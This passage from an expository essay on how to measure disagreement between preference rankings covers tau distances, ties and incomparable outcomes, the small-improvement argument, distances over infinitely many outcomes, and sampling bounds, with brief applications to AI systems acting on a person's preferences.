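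Choices can also affect later menus. Someone who spends the whole travel budget on one holiday has fewer options for the next. If Ann and Bob would spend differently, they would face different later menus, and the distance between their rankings depends on whose menus we use. For someone deciding whether to let Bob choose, the relevant menus are the ones Bob would face, and a record of Ann's choices may not include them.

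## Ties, missing judgements and incomparable outcomes

Counting reversed pairs and counting different choices both work best when each agent has ranked every pair of outcomes. But people often leave pairs unranked. Ann may be indifferent between two holidays, she may have a preference that nobody has asked her about, or the holidays may be incomparable for her, even if she knows both well.

Indifference is transitive, so if Ann finds *a* as good as *c*, and *c* as good as *b*, she also finds *a* as good as *b*. Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011) point out in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* that incomparability is not transitive. Ann may be unable to compare *c* with either *a* or *b* and still prefer *a* to *b*. A missing judgement differs from both because we could obtain it by asking her another question.

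Some gaps in a ranking look like missing data but would remain however many questions the agent answered. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, give the example of a family or committee that ranks one outcome above another only when its members agree. Its ranking has a gap wherever they disagree, even if each member's own ranking is complete.

How we score the candidates a voter leaves off a ballot can change how far two voters appear to disagree. Suppose a voter faces five candidates and lists only a. First place is worth 4 points, second place 3, and so on down to 0. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) describes two ways to score the other four candidates. One gives each of them the average of the remaining points, which is 1.5, and the other gives each of them 0. If a second voter ranks a, b, c, d, e, the two voters' points differ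 by a total of 4 under the first convention and 6 under the second. The first convention suits a voter who has no view about the other four, while the second makes more sense if the voter left them off to vote against them.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers disagree about whether any outcomes are really incomparable. The best-known argument that some are starts from a small improvement, and Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, applies it to a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea:

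1. The coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than the tea.
2. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to you than the original tea.
3. The more fragrant tea would not taste better to you than the coffee.

As in Raz's choice of careers, the coffee and the original tea can't taste equally good to you either, because the more fragrant tea would then have to taste better than the coffee. The argument predates the philosophical debate about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a version about preferences to Duncan Luce, who published it in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

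One objection to the first premise is that one drink may taste better to you even though you can't tell which. Chang chose drinks to make this hard to believe, since you have some authority over what tastes better to you. A sceptic could grant this and still attribute harder cases, such as a choice of career, to ignorance. Chang replies with the example of a hiring committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. If such judgements are common, the sceptic has to explain why careful people keep making the same mistake.

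Chang also gives a version that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement of a particular case. Suppose that one dollar of salary can't turn the worse of two very different careers into the better one. With enough extra salary the first career would be better than the second, and with a large enough cut it would be worse, so at some salary in between it is neither. If the two were equally good at that salary, fifty cents more would make the first career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar difference would turn the worse career into the better one, which contradicts the supposition.

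This looks like the old puzzle in which one hair can't make the difference between being bald and not, so one reply is that "better than" is merely vague. On this view, which John Broome and others defend, it is neither true nor false that the coffee tastes better, and the same goes for "worse" and "equally good". *The small improvement argument* (2008) claims that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. The first premise is that it is false that the coffee tastes better, but when you taste the drinks, you may notice only that you can't truly say it does.

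Broome also argues that vagueness rules out incomparability. His argument depends on a principle that, according to the encyclopedia, has many counterexamples found by critics. The more modest reply doesn't need this principle. Everyone already accepts that some words are vague, so if vagueness fits the cases, it explains them with fewer new assumptions.

Chang accepts that none of the three usual relations holds in such cases but denies that the items must be incomparable. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they weren't equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad one, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart was clearly more creative than the last sculptor. Chang thinks that such a small difference can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart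 must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Chang calls this fourth relation being "on a par". The argument again moves by small steps, and other philosophers have disputed it.

The distances in use don't distinguish parity from incomparability, since in both cases the agent neither ranks one outcome above the other nor calls them equal. For measurement, it is more useful to ask whether it makes sense to fill in the missing ranking. If "better" is vague, each way of ranking the pair is one way of making the word precise. Similarly, on Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, as the encyclopedia explains it, two items are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one to the other. Both views give a reason to consider every possible ranking of the pair, without favouring any one of them.

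### One case, several scores

Suppose there are only three outcomes, a, b and c. Ann ranks a over b and leaves c unranked against both. Ben ranks a first, b second and c third. They agree about a and b, but Ann has no judgement to compare with Ben's on the other two pairs.

| Treatment of Ann's gaps | Score on tau's scale |
|---|---|
| Leave out the unranked pairs | 1 |
| Count each as half a reversal | 1/3 |
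| Put c first | −1/3 |
| Put c second | 1/3 |
| Put c last | 1 |

The first method, the *gamma coefficient*, takes the number of pairs that two agents rank in the same order, subtracts the number they rank in opposite orders, and divides the result by the sum of the two numbers. It gives Ann and Ben a perfect score based on only one pair. An agent can get a high score by ranking only the easiest pairs.

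*Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) defines a one-sided version for software that chooses on a user's behalf. *Strict preference overlap* is the share of the user's strict preferences that the software also has. If Ann is the user and Ben's ranking is the software's, the overlap is 1, because Ben shares Ann's only strict preference. If Ben is the user and Ann's ranking is the software's, it is 1/3, because Ann shares only one of his three. Pairs that the user hasn't ranked are ignored, but a pair that the user has ranked and the software hasn't lowers the overlap as much as a reversal does.

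The second method charges a penalty for each pair that only one agent has ranked. Ronald Fagin and colleagues, whose *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* proposes several distances of this general kind, designed it for ties. If K is the number of reversed pairs and H is the number of pairs tied in one ranking but not in the other, the distance is

K + pH

where p is a number from 0 to 1. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) reports their result that this is a metric if p is at least 1/2. The reason is easy to see with two outcomes. Going from "a over b" to a tie costs p, and going on to "b over a" costs another p, while a direct reversal costs 1. If p is less than 1/2, the detour is shorter, which breaks the triangle inequality. If p is 0, an agent who is indifferent among all outcomes is at distance zero from everyone.

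Most users seem to choose 1/2, which *Bayesian inference of a new Mallows model for characterising symptom sequences* (2023) describes as a neutral penalty. We can also interpret it as the probability that Ann chooses differently from Ben if she tosses a coin whenever she has no preference between two outcomes. This interpretation fails when both are indifferent, because they would still choose differently half the time if they tossed separate coins, but the distance between them is zero.

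An example from Karnysheva and colleagues shows how the two methods can give different results. A user who wants to stay dry likes an umbrella and a raincoat equally, prefers both to a jacket, and prefers the jacket to a laptop and a set of keys, which are equally useless. One assistant puts the umbrella and the raincoat on top and treats the other three items as equal. A second assistant ranks all five without ties: raincoat, umbrella, jacket, laptop, keys. The first assistant shares six of the user's eight strict preferences, for an overlap of 0.75, and the second shares all eight. But each assistant differs from the user on two pairs that one of them ties and the other ranks, so with a half-point penalty for each such pair, both are at distance 1 from the user.

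Whether the second assistant is better depends on how much harm a false distinction does. The second assistant will always suggest the raincoat over the umbrella, which is harmless to someone who likes them equally. The first assistant may suggest the keys when the jacket is available, and the user will then get wet.

### Every way of filling the gaps

A *completion* of a ranking is a complete ranking that keeps every judgement the agent has made. Ann's ranking has three completions without ties, because c can go first, second or last. Their tau with Ben's ranking ranges from −1/3 to 1, so Ann and Ben may agree fully, disagree on more pairs than they agree on, or fall somewhere in between.

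Reporting the average over the three completions instead can give a different score from the half-point penalty, although both give 1/3 here. If Ben ranked a, c, b, the penalty would still give 1/3, but the completions would give 1/3, 1 and 1/3, for an average of 5/9. The penalty treats each missing pair as a separate coin toss. But if we count Ann's completions equally, her preference for a over b makes some orders more likely: a is above c in two of the three, and c is above b in two of the three.

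For Ann and Ben, the two ends of the range correspond to distances that Brandenburg and colleagues study. The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the smallest number of reversed pairs between any completion of one ranking and any completion of the other. It isn't a metric, since someone who has ranked nothing is at distance zero from everyone. The *Hausdorff distance*, which is a metric, is the number of reversed pairs that remain when we take the completion of either ranking that is hardest to match and match it as closely as possible with a completion of the other. When one of the rankings is complete, this is the largest distance from it to any completion of the other.

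The difference between the Hausdorff distance and the full range matters when both agents have gaps in their rankings. Suppose Ann and Ben both leave a and b unranked and there are no other outcomes. Their Hausdorff distance is zero, because however we complete one ranking, we can complete the other to match. But if we complete the two rankings independently, tau can be 1 or −1. Zero is the right distance if both find the outcomes incomparable, because their preferences are then identical. It is misleading if nobody has asked either of them, because we then know nothing about how far they agree.

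Computing the ends of the range can be slow. Ten outcomes with no judgements between them can be ranked without ties in more than 3.6 million ways. Brandenburg and colleagues prove that finding the nearest-neighbour distance between a complete ranking and one with incomparable outcomes is as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. They prove a similar result for the Hausdorff distance. If the only gaps are ties, computing either distance takes about as long as sorting the list.

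### Bogart's distance and total indecision

In 1973, the mathematician Kenneth Bogart extended the Kemeny–Snell distance to rankings with incomparable outcomes. A reversed pair still adds 2, and each pair that only one agent has ranked adds 1. The distance between Ann and Ben is therefore 2. For rankings without ties, Bogart's distance is twice the distance that a half-point penalty gives.

Nishimura and Ok object that Bogart's distance can put total indecision as far from a ranking as a swap of two outcomes. In their example, one person ranks four outcomes a, b, c, d. A second person swaps b and d, which reverses three pairs. Each reversed pair adds 2, so the distance is 6. A third person can't compare any of the outcomes, which leaves all six pairs unranked. Each unranked pair adds 1, so the distance from the first person's ranking is also 6.

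The first two people choose differently on only four of the eleven menus, because a is best for both whenever it is available. The third person might choose anything from any menu. The top-difference measure gives 8 for the swap and 17 for total indecision.

The gap between 8 and 17 may exaggerate the difference in conduct. If the undecided person picks at random, they will choose differently from the first person on an average of about 6.4 of the eleven menus, compared with 4 for the person who swaps b and d. Nishimura and Ok's measure counts every outcome that the undecided person might pick, although they will pick only one. The undecided person still seems farther from the first person, but by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.1.

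Their measure has its own trouble with gaps, because it can't tell indifference from incomparability. Bogart's distance avoids this, but there is more than one way to extend it to rankings that have both ties and incomparable outcomes. Nishimura and Ok mention one in their 2022 paper and another in 2023. The methods differ only in how far apart they put indifference and incomparability, as we can see with just two outcomes, a and b:

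| The two agents' judgements | Bogart, 2022 version | Bogart, 2023 version | Top-difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b; b over a | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a over b; indifferent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a over b; incomparable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Indifferent; incomparable | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The 2023 version gives 2 in the last row because it compares judgements of the form "at least as good as". An indifferent agent makes that judgement in both directions, and an agent who finds the outcomes incomparable makes it in neither. It seems odd for this difference to count as much as a full reversal, since neither agent would object to the other's choice.

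The top-difference measure can distinguish the two agents if the list of outcomes is longer. Suppose we add a slightly improved version of a. The indifferent agent prefers it to b, while the other agent still can't compare it with b. The agents now differ on two menus, the one with improved a and b and the one with all three outcomes, so the top-difference between them is 2. The zero in the table is therefore partly due to the list having no small improvements.

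### How incomplete a ranking is

Nishimura and Ok also use their measure to find the complete ranking closest to an incomplete one. They prove that this ranking is always a completion and has as many ties as possible without contradicting the agent's judgements. For Ann, who ranks only a over b, the closest complete ranking ties a and c above b. It is at a distance of 1 from hers, while Ben's ranking is at a distance of 3.

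They suggest using the distance to the closest complete ranking as an index of how indecisive someone is. Ann's index would be 1. But someone who can't compare any outcomes would have an index of 0, because total incomparability is at distance zero from total indifference, which is a complete ranking. The index therefore can't measure indecision in general, since it gives the least decisive person possible the same score as someone whose ranking is complete.

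Bogart's distance does better here. In the 2023 version, the distance to the closest complete ranking is the number of incomparable pairs, which is 2 for Ann and 3 for someone who can't compare any of the three outcomes. But the distance doesn't help us choose a completion, because every completion that ranks all the incomparable pairs strictly is equally close. Nishimura and Ok regard this as a serious defect, which it is for their purpose.

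Even a unique closest complete ranking may include judgements that the agent would reject. Suppose someone scores jobs from 1 to 5 for pay and for interest, and prefers one job to another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Nishimura and Ok prove that the closest complete ranking orders jobs by the sum of the two scores. A point of pay then counts as much as a point of interest, though the person may have left a better-paid job and a more interesting one unranked against each other because they didn't accept any such rate of exchange.

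### Sets of utility functions

We can represent an incomplete ranking with a set of utility functions instead of filling its gaps. The agent prefers one outcome to another if every function gives it at least as high a value and at least one gives it a higher value. The agent is indifferent if every function gives the two outcomes the same value. If one function gives the first outcome a higher value and another function gives the second a higher value, the outcomes are incomparable.

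Robert Aumann began the study of expected utility without completeness in 1962. He showed that, under suitable conditions, a single utility function can respect all the strict preferences between lotteries of an agent with incomplete preferences, but such a function also ranks pairs that the agent doesn't. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of utility functions can represent the agent's preferences exactly if they satisfy the usual conditions of expected utility theory apart from completeness. The agent then finds one lottery at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set.

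Two functions are enough for Raz's choice between careers in law and music:

| Career | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Law, slightly better paid | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Clarinet | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Oboe | 0.41 | 0.59 |

Both functions rank the better-paid legal career above the original one. But one function ranks both legal careers above playing the clarinet, and the other ranks neither above it, so the small improvement doesn't settle the choice between law and the clarinet.

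A set of functions can also contain information that a list of unranked pairs leaves out. Law (at the original salary), clarinet and oboe are all incomparable with one another, so they have six completions without ties. But no weighted average of the two functions puts law between the clarinet and the oboe. The order is clarinet, oboe, law if the second function has more weight, and law, oboe, clarinet if the first does. If we compare this agent with someone who ranks clarinet, law, oboe, tau runs from −1 to 1 across all six completions, but it is either 1/3 or −1/3 if we allow only the two orders that the weighted averages produce. The second range is narrower because it reflects how alike the two musical careers are.

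Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that a single reward or utility function assumes complete preferences, and that common ways of training AI systems on human judgements use such a function. They mention that utilities made up of several numbers, or of intervals, can represent incomplete preferences. A system that learns a single number for each outcome has to compare every pair of outcomes, including pairs that people's preferences leave unranked, and its designers may not know which pairs those are.

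### A condition that runs one way

When one agent acts on behalf of another, we can ask for less than identical rankings. An AI system could keep every strict preference the person has and rank all other pairs of outcomes in any way. Karnysheva and colleagues call this *partial alignment*. A system meets the condition exactly when its strict preference overlap with the person is 1. Ben's ranking meets it for Ann, but Ann's doesn't meet it for Ben.

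The condition has to be about strict preferences. Suppose we required instead that whenever the person finds x at least as good as y, the system does too. A person who is indifferent between x and y finds each at least as good as the other, so the system would have to be indifferent as well, even though we meant to give it some freedom in such cases. A system that was indifferent among all outcomes would also meet this requirement, even if the person had strong preferences.

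The freedom is harmless if the person is indifferent, because they lose nothing whichever outcome the system picks, but it is less clearly harmless if the outcomes are incomparable. Suppose one system ranks the clarinet career first, then the better-paid legal career, then the original legal career. A second system ranks the better-paid legal career first, then the original one, then the clarinet career. Both rankings respect the person's one strict preference, which is for the better-paid legal career over the original. But if the first system exchanges the better-paid legal career for the clarinet career, and the second later exchanges the clarinet career for the original legal career, the person ends up worse off than they started. A single system with a stable, complete ranking couldn't do this, because it would only make exchanges that move up its ranking, which puts the better-paid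 legal career above the original.

Missing judgements are the most dangerous kind of gap for this condition. If Ann has never considered c, a system can rank c anywhere, even first, without violating the condition, though she might find c disastrous. The fewer preferences we have on record, the easier the condition is to meet, and if a person had no recorded preferences, any system would count as perfectly aligned with them.

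## Rankings over infinitely many outcomes

Counting pairs or menus works only if the number of outcomes is finite. The number is infinite when outcomes differ in an amount of money, a date or a temperature. It is also infinite in the continuous environments where engineers train some machines, because a position can take any value in a range.

Suppose Ann and Ben are ranking square gardens with sides from 0 to 100 metres. Let x be the side length in hundreds of metres, so x runs from 0 to 1. Ann always prefers larger gardens. Ben also prefers larger gardens up to x = 1/2, but he would rather have no garden than one above that size, and among those he prefers smaller ones. They agree about a pair of gardens only if x is at most 1/2 for both.

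To find tau, we would divide the number of pairs Ann and Ben agree on by the number of all pairs. Both numbers are infinite, and comparing the sizes of infinite sets doesn't help, because there are exactly as many agreeing pairs as pairs altogether. Halving the sides of any two gardens gives a pair on which Ann and Ben agree, and doubling them again recovers the original pair. A similar matching works for the reversed pairs. The agreeing pairs and the reversed pairs are both uncountable, meaning that even an endless list couldn't include them all.

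### The share depends on the spread

We need a *measure* in the mathematical sense, a rule that assigns a size or probability to sets of pairs. The obvious way to get one is to draw two gardens independently at random. Agreement is then the probability that Ann and Ben rank them the same way, which depends on how we draw the gardens.

| What we spread evenly | Chance that a garden has x of 1/2 or less | Share of agreement | Tau |
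|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| x squared | 1/4 | 1/16 | −7/8 |
| The square root of x | 0.71 | 1/2 | 0 |

The first two rows are equally natural. If x is the side of a garden in hundreds of metres, x squared is its area in hectares. A garden with x = 1/2 has an area of a quarter of a hectare, so if we spread areas evenly, only a quarter of gardens are that size or smaller. Describing gardens by area doesn't change what either person prefers, but it cuts their agreement from 1/4 to 1/16. Other powers of x can give any share between 0 and 1.

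Kemeny and Snell's neutrality condition, that renaming the outcomes should make no difference, can't settle which distance to use. Suppose we rename the gardens by stretching the scale, so that a side of 50 metres becomes one of 90 and larger gardens stay larger. Ann's ranking stays the same, but Ben's becomes the ranking of someone who turns against gardens at 90 metres instead of 50. A neutral distance would therefore put Ben and this other person equally far from Ann, although the other person seems to agree with her about far more. This can't happen with five outcomes and no ties, because any renaming that changes a name then changes Ann's ranking.

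### Endless lists

Some infinite sets, called countably infinite, are small enough that an endless list can include every member. Examples are the set of fractions between 0 and 1 and the set of all possible texts of finite length.

No probability measure gives every member of a countably infinite set the same probability. The probabilities must add up to 1, but their total would be infinite if each were the same positive number and zero if each were zero. So any probability measure on the set of all texts has to favour some of them, for instance the shorter ones.

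We could instead work out the share of agreement among the first n outcomes on the list and find its limit as n grows. But the limit depends on the order of the list. Suppose x can only be a fraction. If the list alternates between fractions up to 1/2 and fractions above it, Ann and Ben's share of agreement tends to 1/4. If the list repeatedly takes one fraction from the lower half and then two from the upper half, it still includes every fraction, but the share tends to 1/9.

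Counting different choices has the same problem. Nishimura and Ok mention an obvious way to extend their top-difference measure, which is to calculate it on every finite set of outcomes and take the upper limit of the results. They call this "a rather coarse approach" because it can't distinguish between any two quasi-linear preferences on the plane. A preference is quasi-linear if a person values each outcome at an amount of money plus the value of some other good. Suppose three people value a holiday at the money they have left plus 100, 101 or 1,000 euros for each day away. The first two have nearly the same preferences, but they choose differently between one day away with no money left and no days away with 100.50 euros left. They still choose differently if we add any number of worse outcomes to that menu, so the total number of different choices has no limit. By this measure, all three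 people are infinitely far apart.

Dividing by the largest possible total doesn't fix this. The share of menus with different choices is 100% on the smallest set that contains a disagreement, so the upper limit would be 100% for any two people who disagree about anything. Nishimura and Ok leave the infinite case as "a major problem for future research".

### Rankings as sets of pairs

Economists who study markets with many traders met infinite sets of outcomes early, since a trader can hold any quantity of a good. They wanted to say when two traders are nearly alike, and they did it without counting. Khan and Sun (1987), in *On a Reformulation of Cournot-Nash Equilibria*, recount the history. It begins with a paper that circulated in 1964 and appeared as Kannai's *Continuity Properties of the Core of a Market* (1970). Yakar Kannai picked one utility function for each preference and defined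 the distance between two preferences as the largest value, over all bundles of goods x, of

|u(x) − v(x)| / (1 + |x|²)

where u and v are the two utility functions and |x| is the size of the bundle. The denominator makes differences over enormous bundles count for little, so Kannai's distance already contains a decision about which outcomes matter.

Gerard Debreu then proposed treating a ranking as the set of pairs (x, y) in which the agent finds x at least as good as y. If x and y run from 0 to 1, each ranking is a region of a square, and Ann's is the triangle where x is at least y. The distance between two rankings is the *Hausdorff distance* between their regions, which is the farthest that any point in either region lies from the other region.

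Suppose Fay's ideal garden has sides of 90 metres, and she prefers sizes closer to that. She finds 80 metres as good as 100, so the pair (0.8, 1) is in her region but not in Ann's. The nearest pair in Ann's region is (0.9, 0.9), which we reach by changing each garden by 0.1. The distance between two pairs is the larger of the two changes, so these pairs are 0.1 apart. No point of either region is farther than this from the other region, so the distance between Fay's ranking and Ann's is 0.1.

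Werner Hildenbrand replaced Debreu's distance with a closely related notion, *closed convergence*, which also works when the set of outcomes has no bounds. A sequence of rankings converges to a limit in this sense if two things hold:

- Every pair in the limit's region is approached by pairs from the regions in the sequence.
- Whenever pairs from infinitely many of those regions approach some pair, that pair is in the limit's region.

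If the outcomes form a closed and bounded range, as the gardens do, this is the same as the Hausdorff distance shrinking to zero. Khan and Sun add that, for preferences on which more is always better, it also agrees with Kannai's notion.

Closed convergence is attractive because it ensures that similar preferences lead to similar choices. If someone strictly prefers x to y, then anyone with a close enough ranking will also prefer any outcome close enough to x over any outcome close enough to y. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) points out that closed convergence is the weakest notion of nearness with this property, which is a good reason to use it when choices matter most. However, *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that preferences can converge while the utility functions that represent them don't.

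The approach needs a distance between outcomes to measure the distance between rankings, and a finite list of candidates may not come with one. Nishimura and Ok note that if we put all the candidates equally far apart, the Hausdorff distance only shows whether two rankings are the same.

Preferences also have to be continuous, which means that a strict preference still holds after any small enough change in the two outcomes. Ben's preferences aren't continuous, because he prefers a 50-metre garden to none but prefers none to a garden of 50 metres and one centimetre. Such jumps aren't always odd, since a person may care a great deal about staying inside a legal limit.

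### Limits without amounts

Fay's distance is 0.1 when we measure gardens by their sides. If we measure them by area, her two equally good gardens are 0.64 and 1 hectare, the midpoint is 0.82, and the distance is 0.18. Changing the scale can also reverse a comparison. Suppose Gus thinks 15-metre sides are the worst size, too small to sit in but large enough to need weeding, and prefers sizes farther from it. For Gus, having no garden is exactly as good as having one with 30-metre sides.

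| Compared with Ann | Fay | Gus | Closer to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff distance, by side | 0.10 | 0.15 | Fay |
| Hausdorff distance, by area | 0.18 | 0.045 | Gus |
| Pairs reversed, sides spread evenly | 2% | 4.5% | Fay |
| Pairs reversed, areas spread evenly | 7% | 0.1% | Gus |

Both distances still go to zero as Fay's ranking approaches Ann's. If Fay's ideal moves from 90 metres to 99 and then to 99.9, her distance from Ann falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001 by side, and from 0.18 to 0.02 to 0.002 by area. Closed convergence therefore determines whether a series of rankings approaches Ann's, but many distances are compatible with it, and they give different values for how far any particular ranking is from hers. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) acknowledge this in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* and fix "one compatible metric".

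The Hausdorff distance also fails the test that only opposite preferences should be at the greatest distance. Someone who always prefers smaller gardens is at the maximum distance from Ann, 0.5, but so is anyone who thinks having no garden is at least as good as having the largest one, including someone who is indifferent among all gardens. This is because the pair (0, 1) is in their region and is 0.5 away from Ann's. If Fay's ideal were 50 metres, she would be at the maximum distance even though she and Ann would agree about half of all pairs. The distance depends on the worst single mismatch and ignores how common mismatches are.

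According to Khan and Sun, Graciela Chichilnisky wanted a notion of nearness that took account of size. Hers is sensitive to the size of the set of outcomes worse than a given one, and it draws finer distinctions than closed convergence. But she too defines it only from nearness among outcomes, so it supplies no measure and doesn't determine how far apart two rankings are. Khan and Sun conclude that the merits of each notion depend on the economic problem.

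### Doing without nearness among outcomes

Pablo Schenone objects that how near outcomes are to each other usually has nothing to do with anyone's decisions. *Final topology for preference spaces* (Schenone, 2021) gives the example of a consumer who gains nothing from having more than 10 units of either of two goods. On the usual scale, 10 units of each good is far from 1,000 units of each, but the consumer is indifferent between the two bundles. Schenone argues that whether a thousand dollars is close to a million should depend on what the person gets out of the extra money.

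The published version, *Final Topology for Preference Spaces* (Schenone, 2025), therefore defines nearness among rankings without using any nearness among outcomes. For any finite set of outcomes that Ann ranks without ties, the rankings that order the set as she does form a neighbourhood of her ranking. A sequence of rankings approaches Ann's if, for every such set, all the rankings from some point on order it as she does. Schenone derives this definition from the requirement that an economic model's results vary continuously with preferences exactly when they vary continuously with utility functions.

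The demand implies that every sequence of rankings approaches total indifference. For example, the utility functions x, x/2, x/3 and so on all represent Ann's ranking, but they shrink towards a function that is zero everywhere, which represents total indifference. So even the unchanging sequence "Ann, Ann, Ann" approaches total indifference. No useful distance can reproduce this, because it would have to put every ranking at distance zero from total indifference and therefore, by the triangle inequality, at distance zero from every other ranking.

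Excluding ties removes the problem, because two different strict rankings always disagree about some pair, and that pair separates them. But then no ranking can change gradually into another. If Ann gradually went from preferring x to preferring y, her utilities for the two would be equal at some point, and that would be a tie. To allow ties and still separate different rankings, Schenone has to bring back an outside notion of nearness among outcomes. The preferences must then be continuous and have no gaps between levels. They must also be *locally strict*, meaning that whenever someone finds x at least as good as y, there are outcomes x′ and y′, as close as we like to x and y respectively, such that x′ is strictly better than y′.

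Schenone's notion and closed convergence can give opposite answers. For example, a sequence of people might rank gardens as Ann does, except that each puts certain tiny gardens above everything else. The first person does this for gardens with sides of around a metre, the next for around a centimetre, the next for around a millimetre, and so on. Any particular garden is eventually too large to be affected, so these rankings approach Ann's by Schenone's definition. They don't under closed convergence, because each of these people prefers some almost non-existent garden to the largest one, while Ann prefers the largest garden to none. The difference depends on a judgement about gardens rather than about anyone's ranking of them, namely whether a one-millimetre garden is nearly the same outcome as no garden. For most purposes it surely is.

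### From sampled pairs to distances

Nobody can ask Ann about every pair of gardens, so we learn about agreement from a sample. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers and colleagues work out when a sample is enough. An experimenter draws pairs at random from some measure and asks a person to choose from each. The person may make mistakes but is always more likely to choose the outcome they prefer. The experimenter then picks, from a class of candidate preferences, the one that conflicts with the fewest choices, which amounts to minimising the Kemeny–Snell distance on the sampled pairs.

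Chambers and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to the person's true preference under a few conditions. The candidates must be continuous and locally strict, and the class must contain the limits of its own convergent sequences. The measure must give every region of outcomes some probability and give ties none. The main step is to show that two different preferences of this kind can't disagree about just a few isolated pairs:

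1. Suppose one person finds x at least as good as y, and another strictly prefers y to x.
2. By continuity, the second person still has that preference if we change x and y slightly.
3. By local strictness, one of these small changes gives a pair on which the first person strictly prefers the counterpart of x.
4. By continuity again, the first person has the same strict preference about all pairs close enough to that one.

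So the two people disagree about a whole region of pairs, and any measure that covers every region gives this one a positive probability. Asking enough random questions will therefore reveal the disagreement. Without these conditions, someone could share Ann's ranking but put the garden with sides of exactly 70 metres last, and a random draw would have no chance of revealing the difference.

The choice of measure thus makes no difference to where the estimate ends up, as long as every region is covered. It does affect how long the estimate takes to get there. Chambers and colleagues define a quantity r(η) which, if people make no mistakes, is proportional to the smallest share of reversed pairs between any two candidates at least η apart. If the class of candidates isn't too rich, the number of questions needed to get within η of the truth, with a chance of failure of at most δ, grows no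 faster than

ln(1/δ) / r(η)²

Suppose the candidates are people like Fay, each with an ideal size, and we spread sides evenly. At a distance of 0.1, Fay disagrees with Ann on about one pair in 50. If Fay's ideal is 99 metres, the distance is 0.01 and they disagree on about one pair in 5,000. The share of reversed pairs falls with the square of the distance, so the bound on the number of questions grows with the inverse fourth power of the distance. Getting ten times closer could therefore take 10,000 times as many questions.

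With a richer class, r(η) can be zero, and when it is, no number of questions gives a guarantee. One of Chambers and colleagues' examples applies to the gardens. Suppose Hal's utility falls steadily from 1 at no garden to 0 at a side of one metre, then climbs steadily back to 1 at 100 metres, the largest size. If we spread side lengths evenly, Hal and Ann disagree about exactly 1% of pairs. If the low point is at one centimetre instead, they disagree about 0.01%. But Hal's Hausdorff distance from Ann is 0.5 in both cases, the same as for someone with exactly opposite preferences.

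For any finite list of actual gardens, some version of Hal gives the same answers as Ann, because we can put his low point below the smallest garden on the list. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers and colleagues go further and show that an experimenter can fit preferences to more and more of a person's answers, match every one, and still end up concluding that the person is indifferent among all outcomes. As Hal's low point moves towards zero, the limit isn't a ranking in the usual sense, because it breaks transitivity. Having no garden is exactly as good as having a garden of any size, yet larger gardens are still better than smaller ones.

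Ninety-nine per cent agreement on random pairs is therefore weak evidence about the remaining pairs unless we can rule out people like Hal. Chambers and colleagues suggest ruling them out with facts that everyone accepts, such as that more of every good is better. This assumption is reasonable for money or food, but it is hardest to defend for the outcomes people know least about, where a surprising preference would also be easiest to miss.

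### Choosing a measure

A few comparisons hold under every measure. If Fay's ideal is 90 metres and another person's is 80, the other person reverses every pair that Fay reverses from Ann's order. Fay is therefore at least as close to Ann however we weight the pairs. This is the infinite version of Kemeny and Snell's idea of one ranking lying between two others. But most rankings can't be compared this way, including Fay's and Gus's.

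For those, we have to choose a measure. One candidate is a prior that reflects which choices are likely to come up, like Baldiga and Green's distribution over menus. The prior has to assign probabilities to pairs of outcomes, because knowing how likely each outcome is isn't enough. Suppose we spread sides evenly, but Ann and Ben only ever compare gardens of nearly the same size, as they might when choosing between similar houses. They agree whenever both gardens have sides below 50 metres, which happens about half the time, instead of the quarter we get from independent draws. We also have to decide whose prior to use, since Ann and Ben may expect different choices.

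Another option is to count only the outcomes that someone could bring about. If the largest plot for sale has sides of 60 metres, larger gardens are excluded, and an even spread over the rest gives Ann and Ben an agreement of 69%. This has the advantage that what is for sale doesn't depend on anyone's expectations. But knowing which outcomes are reachable doesn't settle how to spread the measure over them, so the problem of sides and areas remains. The result also changes with the limits. If a plot with 100-metre sides comes up for sale, agreement drops from 69% to 25%, though neither person has changed their mind.

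We could also weight outcomes by importance, as a political analyst might give the main tickets in Nishimura and Ok's election more weight than the minor ones. With a continuous range, we would weight regions instead of single outcomes. Weighting by importance is the natural choice if we are worried about rare disasters, since a prior would give them almost no weight. But the weights depend on a judgement about what matters, and if Ann and Ben also disagree about that, they could report different levels of agreement.

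When there is no good reason to prefer one measure, it seems better to report a range, because a single figure would suggest knowledge that we don't have. Suppose we assume only that every size of garden is between half and twice as likely as it would be under an even spread of sides. Then the chance that a garden has sides of 50 metres or less is between 1/4 and 3/4, and Ann and Ben's agreement is between 1/16 and 9/16. An even spread would give an agreement of 1/4.

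If we weight by importance, we also have to ask how much worse one garden is than another for Ann. We can't learn this from the rankings, so we need her preferences over lotteries. There are infinitely many lotteries even over five outcomes, but they are easier to handle than gardens, because an expected-utility ranking of all of them depends on only five numbers.

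## Strength of preference and the problem of scale

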